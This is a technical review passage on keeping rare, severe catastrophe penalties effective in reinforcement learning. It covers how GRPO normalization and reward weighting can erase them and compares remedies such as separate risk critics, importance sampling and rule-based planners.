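Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, reports a similar collapse with a penalty for long answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned 1 for solving a school mathematics problem and lost up to 0.3 for length. When all five answers to a problem were wrong, the shortest scored best. Accuracy fell from about 72 per cent to an average of 8 per cent in 40 training steps, and answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Without the division, accuracy stayed at 72 per cent. Yu also avoided the collapse by ignoring groups in which the answers were all right or all wrong, which raised accuracy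 to 75 per cent. The same filter would be dangerous if it were based only on task success, because it would discard a group in which every answer solved the task but one also caused a catastrophe.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Many systems add several rewards together before GRPO normalizes the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. In a group of two answers, each with two rewards of 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, so satisfying both requirements counts no more than satisfying one. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when one answer satisfies both requirements and the other satisfies neither.

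They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to call software tools. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for correct format was 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

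When the division was dropped, 0 per cent of responses had the correct format, which is the strongest evidence here against simply removing it. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward, so the format reward had little influence without rescaling. A penalty of 1,000 would make that imbalance far worse.

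Normalizing each reward separately preserves the weight the designer gives to a catastrophe. If the catastrophe has its own reward of 0 or −1, a single catastrophe in a group of eight contributes −2.65 times that weight to the advantage, and the ordinary rewards keep their differences. At the junction, the average update for the coin-tossing model would favour the slow route once the weight exceeded about 700. But GDPO then normalizes the combined advantages over the whole batch. With 64 groups of eight per batch, about three quarters of batches contain no catastrophe, and after this final normalization no weight would be large enough to make the average update favour the slow route.

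Changing a reward's weight can also have less effect than a designer expects. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give correct and short answers, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran too long. The model's behaviour changed clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to optimise than correctness, and got more predictable results by giving the length reward only for correct answers.

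Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, studied the same problem for safety limits. Their method measures how often the model breaks each limit and raises the weight on that limit until violations are rare enough. They show that normalizing the combined reward changes the weights:

effective weight = chosen weight × (standard deviation of the cost / standard deviation of the combined reward)

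Suppose four of eight answers earn a task reward of 1 and one answer breaks a limit. Raising the chosen weight on the limit from 100 to 1,000 leaves its effective weight at about 1, because the standard deviation of the combined reward grows in proportion. The effective weight of the task reward falls from about 0.015 to 0.0015. So when the algorithm that sets the weights raises the weight on the limit, the main effect is to weaken the task reward.

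In the experiments, the shared divisor could make a penalty's effective weight either smaller or larger than the chosen weight. In a small grid with lava, agents were allowed to break each limit in 1 per cent of cases. Under the shared divisor they almost never did, because the effective weights fluctuated and were much larger than the small weights chosen. With separate normalization, violations rose towards the permitted rate.

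In simulated driving, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the shared divisor failed to meet a limit that required it to stay on the drivable area in 99 per cent of cases. It complied in only 88.7 per cent of real scenes, even though the weight on the limit rose almost to its maximum, compared with 92.8 per cent under separate normalization. At-fault collision rates were nearly the same under both methods, at a little over 4 per cent. PPO with a learned critic and the same limits reduced the rate to 1.4 per cent but made less progress along the route. All costs were 0 or 1 and training adjusted their weights, so a collision had no fixed penalty comparable to C.

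### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt's rewards vary most when the model succeeds about half the time. They prove that low variance limits the curvature of the prompt's objective, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters change. Larger steps are therefore safe on low-variance prompts, and the division provides them.

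The proof that the division speeds up learning assumes one correct answer per prompt, exact gradients and no interference between prompts. In experiments on mathematics problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in the middle of training. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The argument does not hold for a rare catastrophe. The theory divides by the true standard deviation of the model's rewards on a prompt, which is about 22 for the coin-tossing model at the junction. Dividing every group by 22 would preserve the direction of the average update, but GRPO estimates the standard deviation from eight trips, and the estimate is at most 0.1 in more than 99 per cent of groups.

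Dividing by the group's standard deviation can favour safety when the reward is 0 for a catastrophe and 1 otherwise. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with very large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so an improvement at a success rate of 99.9 per cent counts about 16 times as much as one at 50 per cent. That would help remove the last rare failures. With groups of eight, though, the ratio is only about 1.4, because nearly every group at 99.9 per cent contains no failure to learn from.

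Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found little difference either way in a model with 1 billion parameters. On the other hand, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped the division because it amplifies noise when rewards take many values. The table compares the measured effects of removing it:

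| Study | Rewards | Measure | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, 1.5 billion parameters | 1 for success, up to −0.3 for length | Accuracy | 8% | 72% |
| Yu, 7 billion parameters | same | Accuracy | 0% | 68% |
| Bereket and Leskovec | 0 to about −4.6 | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Hou | 0 or 1 | Accuracy | 53% | 53% and 54% |
| Liu and colleagues | −3 to 3 for calls, 0 or 1 for format | Correct format | 76% | 0% |

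Yu's results without the division and the 0 per cent for the larger model come from single runs. Hou's comparison also changed how the loss treats answers of different lengths. Removing the division helped most where the division had been enlarging a trivial difference or shrinking a rare loss, and hurt where one reward had a much wider range than another. A severe penalty at the junction creates the conditions for both effects.

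### Penalties for tool-using agents

Language models that use software tools could do serious damage, such as deleting a user's files, but the penalties in their training are typically small and target wasted or malformed actions. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains a model to plan chemical syntheses, gives a reward of about 1 for a complete plan, −1 for a failed search and −1.5 if the model never makes a valid tool call. If GRPO normalized these rewards in a group of eight, one −1.5 alongside seven −1s would become −2.65, and so would one −1 alongside seven equally good plans.

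Even a modest penalty can destabilise training. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a penalty weight of one tenth of the success reward did so, while one fortieth improved results and one hundredth made no difference. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. Similarly, a heavy collision penalty can teach a driving agent to stay parked.

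A severe penalty can also disrupt prompt selection in agent training. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) improves training by updating only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. Its filter ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. A group of eight with one catastrophe at C = 1,000 has a variance above 100,000, while a group with ordinary rewards of 0 and 1 has a variance below 0.3. If the share were 90 per cent, the filter would discard all the other prompts in the batch, and GRPO would then normalize the catastrophe to an advantage of −2.65.

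## How can severity be kept without destabilising training?

A remedy for a very large penalty must prevent one catastrophe from disrupting what the agent has learned elsewhere, while still leading the agent to choose the slow route at the junction when C = 1,000. Reward clipping prevents the disruption, but the agent no longer chooses the slow route. Plain squared-error training can teach the agent to choose the slow route, but each catastrophe then produces an error of about 1,000, which can disrupt its other learning.

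The table compares plain training with six other approaches. All of them can lead the agent to the slow route, but they differ in how large an error one catastrophe causes and in how much experience they need. The last column shows the number of fast trips needed to estimate the fast route's value with a standard error of 0.2.

| Approach | Largest error from one catastrophe | Fast trips |
|---|---|---|
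| Plain training with squared error | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Learn the probability of a catastrophe separately | 1 | 25,000 |
| Simulate catastrophes 100 times more often | 10 | 280 |
| Raise the penalty gradually | 1,000 by the end | 25,000 at the full penalty |
| Split rewards by size | 2 in each part | 25,000 |
| Predict values by classification | 1 for each output | 25,000 |
| Forbid dangerous actions by rule | none | none, if the designer knows the risk |

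### Learning the probability separately

The designer decides how bad a catastrophe is, while the agent has to learn how likely it is. Training on a reward of −1,000 mixes the two. Instead, one critic can learn the ordinary rewards, counting a catastrophe as 0, and a second critic can learn the probability p̂ that an action leads to a catastrophe. The agent then ranks its actions by

ordinary value − C × p̂

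At the junction this gives 0.999 − 1,000 × 0.001 = −0.001 for the fast route and 0.8 for the slow one. The second critic's targets are 0 and 1, so its error never exceeds 1, whatever C is.

This protects other states only if the second critic represents p̂ suitably. Suppose the critic is linear and learns by squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. A catastrophe on the fast route then raises p̂ by 0.05 for the safe side street, which has an overlap of 0.5 with the fast route. Multiplied by 1,000, that increase lowers the side street's value by 50, the same drop as in plain training.

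The critic avoids this if it outputs the log-odds of a catastrophe, ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)), and learns by cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The same catastrophe then raises the side street's log-odds by 0.05, which makes a small probability about 5 per cent larger. If p̂ was one in 100,000, the side street's value falls by only 0.0005. The critic should start with a low p̂, because starting at one half would put every action's value at about −500.

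Separating the critics removes the problem of scale but not the statistical one. After 25,000 fast trips, the standard error of the estimated probability is

√(0.001 × 0.999 / 25,000) ≈ 0.0002

Multiplying by C = 1,000 gives an uncertainty of 0.2, the same as averaging the returns directly. To reach that accuracy, the log-odds critic can use a learning rate of 0.08 instead of 0.00008, but it still takes about 8,700 fast trips to halve a small error, the same as the plain critic.

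Bootstrapping can reduce the data needed when a catastrophe develops in stages. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that, in systems with a finite number of states, a bootstrapped method can estimate very small values far more efficiently than direct averaging. Suppose a crash requires three slips in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. Estimating the crash probability to within 20 per cent by counting crashes takes about 25,000 trips. If a simulator can start the vehicle at each stage, about 675 single steps from each are enough to estimate the three slip probabilities and multiply them to get the same accuracy. This does not help at the junction, where the crash happens in one step.

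*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) applies the same separation to any reward that is a sum of components. Its version of SAC has one critic output per component and updates the policy using a sum of the outputs, each multiplied by a chosen weight. Each output estimates its component's return under the agent's actual policy, so a crash critic estimates the agent's own crash risk rather than the risk under the policy that best avoids crashes.

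Experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues show that separate critic outputs alone do not guarantee stability. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the version with separate outputs did much worse than ordinary SAC. Even an untrained policy rarely failed this task, so the replay buffer held few failures, and those few produced huge critic losses. When the researchers removed failures from the task, the two versions performed similarly. The outputs predicted unbounded returns, whereas a probability critic would have kept the errors below 1.

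CAGrad, a method that reweights the components' gradients when they conflict, also restored performance. It tended to give less weight to components with large losses, so it could slow learning about a rare catastrophe. In a two-legged walking task, it cut training speed from 142 to 26 steps per second.

Another way to combine separate critics is to reconcile their gradients. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan et al., 2025) trains one critic for reward and one for safety costs, with extra costs of 100 for a collision and 400 for leaving the permitted area. The algorithm adds the two policy gradients, then searches near their sum for the update that maximises the smaller of the two objectives' improvements. In simulated traffic, its collision rate stayed below that of the same algorithm without gradient reconciliation.

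With the paper's settings, reconciling the gradients at the junction would shrink the average update from −0.20 to −0.02 without changing its direction. The driving agents also received a reward of 12 for every step they survived. With γ = 0.99, surviving indefinitely is worth 1,200, so if a collision ends the episode, losing that reward can deter collisions far more than the penalty of 100.

Many safety methods, such as Constrained GRPO, set a limit on how often catastrophes may happen and replace C with a multiplier that they keep adjusting to meet that limit. At the junction, the multiplier would hover around 199, because the agent always goes fast below that value and never does above it. Zhang and colleagues warn that learned multipliers are prone to large oscillations. The agent still needs enough data to tell whether it is within the limit.

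### Making catastrophes more common in a simulator

Importance sampling deals with the shortage of catastrophes. A simulator produces them more often than they would naturally occur, and the algorithm gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. If the simulator raises the risk on the fast route from 0.001 to 0.1, each catastrophe gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 and each safe trip a weight of 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The weighted rewards are −10 and 1.11, with an average of

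0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1.11 = −0.001

The average is still correct, but the variance falls from 1,001 to about 11, so about 280 fast trips now give as precise an estimate as 25,000 did before. The largest error is about 10.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) presents an algorithm that also chooses the sampling rate. It tracks how much rare events and ordinary events contribute to a state's value, and simulates rare events in proportion to their share. On the fast route, catastrophes contribute −1 and safe trips 0.999, so the algorithm would simulate a catastrophe on half of all trips. The weighted rewards would then be about −2 and 2, and 100 trips enough. The paper proves that the estimates converge for a table and for a linear critic.

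The designer needs a simulator with an adjustable rate of rare events and has to know their true rate. At the junction, knowing that rate is enough to calculate the expected penalty as 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, without a simulation. The method is useful when the designer knows how often something goes wrong but not what follows from it. For example, brakes might fail on one trip in a thousand on either road, and the agent might have to discover that this causes a crash only on the fast one. If the designer overestimates the failure rate by a factor of ten, the estimated penalty will also be ten times too large.

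Frank and colleagues also assume that rare events, such as gusts of wind, occur independently of the agent's current action. This excludes events the agent causes, such as a skid from hard braking. Their algorithm only evaluates a fixed policy. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extend it to learning a policy by combining the same weights with Q-learning. Their agent decides where a computer network should keep backup copies of a user's services. They prove that the tabular version converges to the best policy and also present a deep Q-learning version. They argue that at natural failure rates, an ordinary agent may learn that backups are not worth their cost. In simulations based on recorded data, their agent reduced costs when servers failed.

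In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) learn the probability of a catastrophe as a value between 0 and 1 while also learning which disturbances cause it. In a small grid where the agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, their estimate took an average of 552 episodes to settle, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. The method requires the probabilities of disturbances, such as the behaviour of other vehicles, to be known and controllable, but it doesn't require a model of how the environment responds.

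Even measuring the risk of a finished policy can be impractical without such methods. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, calculate that plain sampling takes about 10¹¹ trials to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10 per cent. The ideal sampler would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it naturally occurs, but a poor sampler can give very noisy estimates.

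A poor sampler can also make a dangerous option look safe. Suppose icy roads cause 90% of the crashes on the fast route and brake failures cause the rest, but the simulator raises only the rate of brake failures, to 0.1. More than three quarters of 280-trip samples would contain no crash on ice. In those samples the fast route appears to be worth about 0.9, with a misleadingly small standard error of about 0.04, so the agent would choose it.

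Corso and colleagues therefore combine several samplers to cover different kinds of failure. Including the natural distribution among them limits the worst-case variance. Adaptive samplers can still fail badly in complicated problems. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports that an existing adaptive method estimated a probability of 0.00223 accurately and one of 0.0000315 reasonably well, but collapsed in a problem with more dimensions, returning an estimate of 9 × 10⁻²⁴.

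Long episodes are also a problem if the algorithm weights whole episodes, because it multiplies the weights of all the steps. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 0.001 risk of catastrophe. If the simulator raises the risk to 0.1 at every step, an episode with no catastrophe gets a weight of about 34,000. If it raises the risk only to 0.01, that weight is about 2.5. Methods that bootstrap after each step can avoid the long product by applying one weight at a time.

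Importance sampling is still common in recent work on measuring risk. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a robot policy that fails on about 3.6 in 10,000 simulated runs. Ordinary testing would take about 280,000 runs to find 100 failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply it to language models. They alter a model's weights so that it produces a rare output more often, then correct for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some with a probability of 10⁻⁹, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method doesn't require knowing the failure rate of an outside system, because the randomness comes from the model's own sampling, whose probabilities are available.

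A designer who cannot change the rate of rare events can instead change where episodes start. *VESPA* (2026) uses formal verification to find states the current policy can reach where a violation is inevitable. It then concentrates further training on those regions and retrains the critic from scratch, because the data have changed. For a crash that depends on chance, such as the one at the junction, starting closer shortens each trip but does not make the crash more likely.

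Prioritised replay needs no simulator, but it can only repeat catastrophes that have already happened. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a statistical model to the largest costs and replays the most extreme ones more often. The extra repetitions distort the estimated risk unless the algorithm corrects for them.

### Raising the penalty gradually

Phasing in a penalty addresses a different problem, in which an agent that fails constantly at first learns to do nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues observed this with a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the robot often stood still because the penalty for falling dominated its decisions. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 during training significantly improved the robot's average forward progress over the first 200,000 updates across ten runs. They note that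 an agent with a constant weight also eventually learned a good policy.

The paper applied the weight when combining the critic's outputs, so changing the weight did not change the scale of the critic's targets. If a designer instead increases the penalty in the reward, the replay buffer will contain both old and new penalties. The pace at which the weight increases also needs care. The paper reports that the weight came close to 1 after a million updates, but its printed formula and settings would bring it to 0.99 in fewer than 7,000 updates.

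At the junction, a weight of 0.01 turns C = 1,000 into an effective penalty of 10, so the agent should go fast until the weight passes 0.199. If the weight rose steadily from 0 to 1 over a million trips, the agent would go fast for about 199,000 of them and have about 199 catastrophes. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. Once the weight reaches 1, the agent faces the same noise as with a constant penalty.

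### Splitting rewards by size

Dann and Thangarajah developed spectral reinforcement learning for tasks such as *Ponglantis*, where rewards suddenly become a thousand times larger. Their two criteria are that training targets should stay within fixed limits however large the rewards become, and that small rewards should still produce meaningful errors after the agent has discovered large ones. In their assessment, PopArt fails the second, and square-root compression fails both.

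Their method treats a reward as if it filled a row of containers with capacities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two and seven eighths of the third, which gives (1, 1, 0.875). In general, the part of reward r in container i, counting from 0, is

sign(r) × clamp((|r| − (2ⁱ − 1)) / 2ⁱ, 0, 1)

where the clamp function keeps its first argument between 0 and 1. The critic learns a separate value for each container. Multiplying these values by the capacities and adding the results gives the total value.

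A penalty of 1,000 fills nine containers and 95.5 per cent of the tenth, all with a negative sign. The fast route's value is 0.998 in the first container and about −0.001 in each of the others. Multiplied by their containers' capacities, those nine small values add up to −0.999. The total is −0.001, so the agent correctly takes the slow route. Dann and Thangarajah prove that, when values are stored in a table, the method behaves exactly like Q-learning as long as the containers can hold the largest reward. Their experiments used 21 containers, which hold about 2.1 million, so a penalty of a billion would be reduced to 2.1 million.

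In *Ponglantis*, the spectral agent scored much higher than agents using PopArt or square-root compression. In a version of *Pong* where rewards doubled with each point scored, it learned to beat the computer comfortably, while the other two agents essentially failed. Across six standard Atari games, it clearly beat both agents in three and lost to the compression agent in one, *Centipede*, where losing a life triggers a stream of small rewards. Dann and Thangarajah suggest that the spectral agent learned to associate small rewards with large ones and so expected too much reward from dying.

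To balance the containers, the algorithm divided each one's loss by the variance of its targets before updating the lower layers. Omitting this step was disastrous in four of the six Atari games.

If the penalty is rare, the balancing could bring back the large updates. If the agent tosses a coin at the junction, a catastrophe is about 45 standard deviations from the average in each of the upper nine containers, whatever the value of C. Small errors also matter, because an error of 0.002 in the tenth container changes the total value by about 1. The method keeps the severity of a catastrophe in principle, but Dann and Thangarajah did not test it on rare penalties.

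### Predicting values by classification

HL-Gauss, the classification method that Farebrother and colleagues prefer, divides a range of possible values into equal bins. For each target value, it centres a bell curve on the target and uses the area under the curve within each bin as that bin's target probability. The critic learns to predict these probabilities by minimising cross-entropy, and its value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The recommended standard deviation is 0.75 bin widths, which spreads each target over about six bins.

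The designer has to choose the range in advance. For the junction, it should extend about three standard deviations beyond −1,000 and 1, so that it cuts off very little of the bell curves. A range from −1,050 to 50 with 55 bins gives a bin width of 20 and a standard deviation of 15. If the critic learns the correct probabilities, the resulting average is about 0.03 below the fast route's true value, because the top of the range cuts off the tip of the curve around 1. This error is much smaller than the 0.8 gap between the routes, so the agent still takes the slow route.

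However, as with C51, such a wide range makes it hard to tell a safe fast trip from a slow one. The designer would need 5,500 bins to make each bin as narrow as the difference of 0.2 between the two trips. A separate critic that estimates the probability of a catastrophe avoids this problem, because the ordinary critic can then use a narrow range.

Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss coped better than squared error when they added random noise of up to 1 to the rewards in Atari data. It also did better in games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action, but about the same in deterministic games. Using the same outputs with squared error brought no benefit, so the improvement came mainly from the loss. But frequent, moderate noise is much easier to learn from than one penalty of 1,000 in a thousand trips.

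### Enforcing safety in the planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded from their analysis of variance that designers should take accidents out of the learning problem. Their driving system learns preferences, called desires, such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A planner that does not learn then chooses the ten-point path for the next second that best fits these desires while obeying fixed rules. For example, the path may not leave the road or come close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time.

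Because the planner rejects paths that break the rules, the reward needs no catastrophe penalty, and the learner handles only ordinary differences in comfort and progress. At the junction, a rule against any route with a crash risk above 1 in 10,000 would force the vehicle to go slow. But it would do so even if the designer considered a catastrophe only as bad as C = 150, which would make the fast route the better choice.

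The main objection is that someone has to write the rules and supply the information they depend on. A rule about other vehicles is only as reliable as the predictions of where they will be, and it does not protect against dangers its writers did not foresee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed their system merging in simulated traffic, but they used proprietary software and did not compare it with other methods. They describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

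An agent can learn the constraint instead. Ju and colleagues trained a simulated robot using several critics, which estimate the probability that the robot will stay up for a fixed number of steps. The system gives more weight to the pessimistic estimates. If the robot's chosen action would make it less safe, a filter changes the action as little as possible. The policy trains with the filter on and learns to need fewer corrections.

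The method led to fewer falls than PPO under disturbances, while returns remained competitive. Looking further ahead helped prevent delayed falls, but made the critics harder to train and sometimes too cautious. The method didn't need a hand-written rule for every kind of fall, but the critics needed examples of falls to learn from, so the shortage of data is still a problem when failures are rare.

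Because the critics' batches contain a fixed share of unsafe examples, the critics overestimate the risk, as intrinsic fear does. That may be acceptable for a filter, but not for a probability that the agent will multiply by C. At the junction, balanced batches raised the coin-tossing agent's estimate to two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. The designer can correct this by dividing the odds by 1,999, the factor by which the batches inflate them, which gives the true odds of about 1 to 999.

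### Testing the whole training system

A designer can test whether the penalty survives the full training code by running a small task with a known break-even point through it. The task should use the same wrappers, optimizer, normalization and batch sizes as the real one. The junction suits this test, with C set to about half the break-even value in one run and about double in another. The last column shows how many fast trips are needed at the higher penalty to reduce the standard error to a quarter of the gap between the routes.

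| Risk on the fast route | Break-even C | Should go fast at C = | Should go slow at C = | Fast trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 19 | 10 | 40 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 199 | 100 | 400 | 64,000 |

Testing several levels of risk matters because some techniques cause problems only when catastrophes are rare. If the agent always goes fast, the default reward wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 leaves the penalty of 40 in the second row unchanged but reduces the penalty of 400 in the third row to the equivalent of about 127. The fast route then appears to be worth 0.87, and the agent wrongly prefers it. Testing on both sides of the break-even point also reveals excessive caution, such as when prioritised replay makes an agent avoid a risk worth taking.

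In the real task, the designer can compare the predicted risk of a catastrophe with the number of catastrophes that occur. MacGlashan and colleagues examined the separate crash value of an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. This value sometimes rose above zero, although a crash could only lose points. The problem was worst with a small replay buffer of 20,000 steps. Capping the targets at zero and penalising positive predictions corrected the values but did not change how well the agent learned to land.

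The same group measures how much each part of the reward affects the agent's decisions by removing that part from the critic's total and seeing how the preferred change in action differs. A penalty can contribute a lot to the predicted value and still have no effect on decisions if it is the same for every action. For example, if a vehicle's brakes have already failed, a crash may be equally likely whichever route it takes.

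Finally, the designer can double C and retrain. At the junction, the fast route's estimated value should fall from −0.001 to about −1. If the estimate hardly changes, some part of the training system is still limiting the penalty.
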